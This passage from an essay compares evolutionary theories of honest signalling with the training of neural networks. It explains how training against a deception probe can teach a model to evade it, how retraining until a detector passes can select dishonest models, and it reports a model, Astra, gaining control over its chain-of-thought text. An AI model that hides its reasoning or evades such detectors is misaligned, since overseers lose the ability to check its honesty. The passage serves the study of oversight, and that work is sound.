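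Training also changes a network differently from how mutation changes an animal. Koliofotis's defence of Frank depends on it being hard for a mutation to change conduct without changing its visible sign. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, calculates which small change to each weight would improve the score, for all the weights at once. If many small changes together could separate the sign from the conduct, training may find them far sooner than random mutation would.

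When developers train directly against a probe, that calculation runs through the probe and shows which changes would lower its score. Evolution has nothing comparable, since a partner's suspicion doesn't direct the mutations in a liar's genes. Training this way can also change the disposition behind the sign, as seems to have happened with the refitted probes, and can do so more thoroughly than a single mutation could.

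Another difference is that every copy of a model has the same weights. A human cheat starts out rare among honest people, who may learn to avoid him, but a new version of a model can replace an entire population of agents at once, leaving no honest majority to notice the change. The stable mixtures of honest people and cheats that Frank described have no equivalent among identical copies, although copies with different instructions can behave differently. Inspection is more worthwhile when copies are identical, because what a developer learns about one applies to all the others under the same instructions. She can also run the same test thousands of times, which a person would not tolerate.

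Finally, developers can keep a detector out of training and use it only to check the result, so that training puts no pressure on the model to evade it. Evolution can't do this, because any sign that partners respond to affects who prospers. Developers also select on the detector, however, if they retrain whenever a model fails the check and release the first one that passes.

This is much weaker selection than gradient descent, but it can still pass mostly dishonest models when honest ones are rare. Suppose the detector passes every honest model and one in ten dishonest ones. If half of all training runs produce an honest model, about 9% of the models that pass are dishonest. If only one run in twenty does, about two-thirds are.

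A reading can also become less reliable when nobody trains against it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet Astra's control over that text grew during reinforcement learning. The company doubts that the model's design explains this difference from earlier models. It found that Astra's control grew along with its ability to work without writing anything down, and it is trying to find out whether future training can reverse the change.
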